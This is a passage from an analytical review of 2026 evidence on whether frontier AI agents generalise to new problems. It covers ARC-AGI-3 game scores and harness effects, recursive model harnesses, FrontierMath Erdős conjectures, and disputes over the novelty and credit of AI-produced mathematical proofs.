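These researchers trained models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters, and even the step from 3 to 7 billion reversed the effect of BabyAI training on WebShop performance. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, without training it on their games. It solved 84% of Sokoban puzzles and all the FrozenLake ones within eight attempts, while the untrained 1.5B model solved just under half of each. Larger models may therefore find it easy to interpret games that are unfamiliar to small ones.

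These interface failures are therefore weak evidence about frontier agents, which have probably trained on far more kinds of commands and descriptions. The strategy failures are harder to extrapolate to frontier agents because few of these experiments isolate them. A good test would keep the interface fixed and make the practised method fail, as the eight-door level does, and repeat this with models of several sizes. Frontier models face new rules and goals in unfamiliar games such as ARC-AGI-3, but experimenters cannot control what those models learned beforehand.

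## Observation: frontier models on unfamiliar games and open research problems

In 2026, frontier models learned to play games without being given the rules and solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These models were the strongest agents available. An open problem has no complete solution for a model to copy, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell from a success how much of the method an agent already knew.

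### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of abstract, turn-based games that use no language. The player has to learn by playing what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games. About 500 members of the public played them, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs, so aimless actions lower the score even if the model eventually wins.

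The best frontier model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 was released, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same harness. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context. With this second harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

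Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for planned changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

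Astra had probably encountered this way of working in training, though the rules of each game may well have been new to it. Public code contains many maze solvers, and plenty of textbooks recommend testing a prediction before relying on it. The games are therefore good evidence that an agent can apply a general strategy of experimenting in an unfamiliar environment, but weak evidence that it can invent one. They also provide little evidence for or against Byrnes's claim that frozen weights can't support many new concepts that build on one another. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

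Astra may also have practised on similar games. ARC Prize has published some demonstration games, and a developer could write thousands more like them for RL. The scores above come from games outside the public set, so Astra can't have earned them by memorising public solutions. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't address whether Astra practised on similar games. If it did, the result would still have some value because each test game has its own rules, but the test would be less about unfamiliar environments and more about new games of a familiar kind.

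### The model and the program around it

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
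| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the same model scored 17.5% with the Standard harness, which discards its earlier reasoning, and 98.0% with the harness that preserves it. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games when it kept its earlier reasoning. Part of the gap may be an interface failure. If OpenAI trained Astra with its reasoning preserved, a harness that discards it would be unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize still regards the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies, and argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to cope with that harness.

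ARC Prize describes the adapter as containing nothing about any particular game. Duke University researchers, by contrast, tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that people had written for one game. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the strategy was in the harness and didn't transfer to the unfamiliar game.

Other harnesses supply a strategy meant to work for any game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which makes the agent check each guess about the rules against all its past observations before acting again. Another, Tycho, has the model build a runnable simulation of the game and try to prove it wrong. Tycho's developers reported 100% on the public demonstration games in July, before Astra's release, but the entries on this leaderboard are self-reported.

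Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that a harness can make a new task manageable by splitting it into familiar pieces. Their main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps a long text outside the model's context. The model writes code that reads parts of the text and sends them to fresh copies of the model. For example, to count the complaints among 1,000 messages, the code might send batches of 20 to be labelled and add up the results. With 8,000 messages, the same program runs for longer, but each call is no harder.

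Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training, but its gains carried over poorly to the longer tasks. With the RLM harness, scores on long tasks rose along with scores on short ones. Some of what the model learned also transferred between subjects. For example, training it to find texts in a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

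Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that each call is "locally in-distribution", their phrase for any input the model can handle reliably, whether or not its training data contained anything similar. This is partly circular, because it comes close to saying that the system succeeds when each of its parts does. They do offer some independent support. On long tasks the model wrote programs much like those from its successful training runs, and on one task where they could check the pieces, the copies labelled them about equally well in training and in testing.

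The harness didn't help every model. The table gives average scores on eight harder benchmarks.

| | Older model (Qwen3-30B) | Newer model (Qwen3.8-27B) |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, untrained | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, after RL on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |

Without training, the harness made the older model worse and the newer one much better. RL on short tasks added only 2.4 points to the newer model's average, because the harder benchmarks needed the work to be divided up differently. Training on artificial tasks produced a larger gain, to 58.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 had built those tasks around a suitable method for each benchmark, so the strategy came from another model.

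The system also needed training to combine whole tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that the system trained in this way solved 97.5% of the time, and chained four at a time so that each answer unlocked the next task. The system would have finished about 90% of the chains if success on one task didn't affect the others, but it finished 55%. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered the completion rate to 47%, while training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%.

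These results make it hard to attribute generalisation to the model or its harness alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a better model greatly raised the score, and so did a better harness around the same model. A harness can supply memory and a way to repeat a procedure, but the model still has to find a useful procedure unless someone has written one into the harness.

### Erdős problems that were still open

A problem listed as open can already have a solution in the training data. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open.

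Bloom later helped to build a more careful test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. It uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Most had attracted much attention from mathematicians, so an overlooked solution is unlikely. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The model has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

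Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and the others solved none. In the same run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, but this cost $405, so it didn't count.

Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought the number of conjectures Astra solved to five. It solved two of these in every attempt (six out of six and four out of four), one in two out of four attempts, and the other two in one out of three attempts each. It also failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures. That is about three attempts per conjecture, which is too few to show that the solutions lie outside its practical support, since a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time.

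The test also requires more than a correct idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI disproof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them through a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Later models may be trained on these solutions, and would then need to be tested on the remaining conjectures.

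One of Astra's proofs shows how hard it is to separate a new result from a new strategy. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, concerns networks of points and links. It says that a network with enough links must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size. Suppose the network has $n$ points and $m$ links, and the tree has $k$ points. Write the $n$ points in every possible order, and each time count how many of the later points have a link to the first one. The total over all orders is exactly $2m(n-1)!$. Astra proved that if the network doesn't contain the tree, this total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. So

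$$2m\,(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m \le \frac{k-2}{2}\,n.$$

Any network with more links than this must contain the tree, which is what the conjecture says. Comparing an exact count with a limit on it is a standard method in combinatorics. The choice of what to count and the proof of the limit are new, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the result surprisingly short and elegant. They say that open problems are often solved by arranging existing ideas in a new way, and that experts can take a long time to tell whether a solution contains a significant new idea. They consider one of the other four proofs much harder, and say that nobody yet knows how it relates to earlier work.

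### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. They present 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for single objects that a computer could test.

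OpenAI says almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An elaborate harness is therefore unlikely to have supplied the methods, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

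Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it corrected 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals and a Lean proof for about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

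A Lean proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians had asked about. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done so. The accompanying paper may also contain a different argument from the Lean proof. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team later showed that its Lean proof didn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem. But a reader who studied only the paper could draw the wrong conclusion about how the model did it.

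### New ideas or known techniques

Mathematicians have traced several of the AI proofs to earlier work. In August, OpenAI published ten results by Astra, including the first example of a group (a basic structure in algebra) without a property called soficity. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found the result less novel than it first seemed, but Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called it creative. Another of the ten results, on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces, relied on an argument from a 2016 paper, but OpenAI presented the argument as new in its manuscript.

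Roman Sauer, a mathematician, recognised one of his own techniques in the October release. The technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field, and he had used it in a few unexpected places. The model used it to solve two problems that he considers extremely far apart. He describes the solutions as "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). This is compositional generalisation in research, because the technique and the problems were already known but nobody had applied one to the other.

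The largest claims also rest on human work. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean version stated the right problem, though they don't claim to understand the full 1,147-page argument. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that Balaban's programme faced no obvious obstacle except its complexity, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

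In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports second-hand that researchers have verified the proof. It also quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calling the result in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created.

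The proofs are still important, since people also solve most problems with techniques they learned from others. Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician, said one of the October results would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). But a result can be important without its method being new. A strategy has to be reusable, so the best sign of a new one would be that mathematicians start using it on other problems. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May has already inspired further work. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is the company's own account.

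Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve, which might show where known techniques stop working. The Yang–Mills problem also has a second part, about whether the theory allows particles without mass. Witten believes that no earlier work offers a comparable starting point for it, so a proof of that part would be much better evidence of a new strategy than a proof of the first part.

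### Credit and judgement

An agent can get the important idea from its context as well as from its training data. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A Copenhagen group responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, the announcement is poor evidence that Claude found a new way to make discoveries, even if the enzyme system is new to science. In a similar dispute about Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). To judge either case, one would need to see everything the model received.

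In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but in both case studies the original authors rejected the resulting research. The agents could carry out familiar kinds of work on a new question without producing a result that experts would accept. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and stronger models have appeared since. But no program could check whether this research was convincing, whereas in the mathematical tasks an agent can use a Lean checker to find out that a proof has failed, and then try again.
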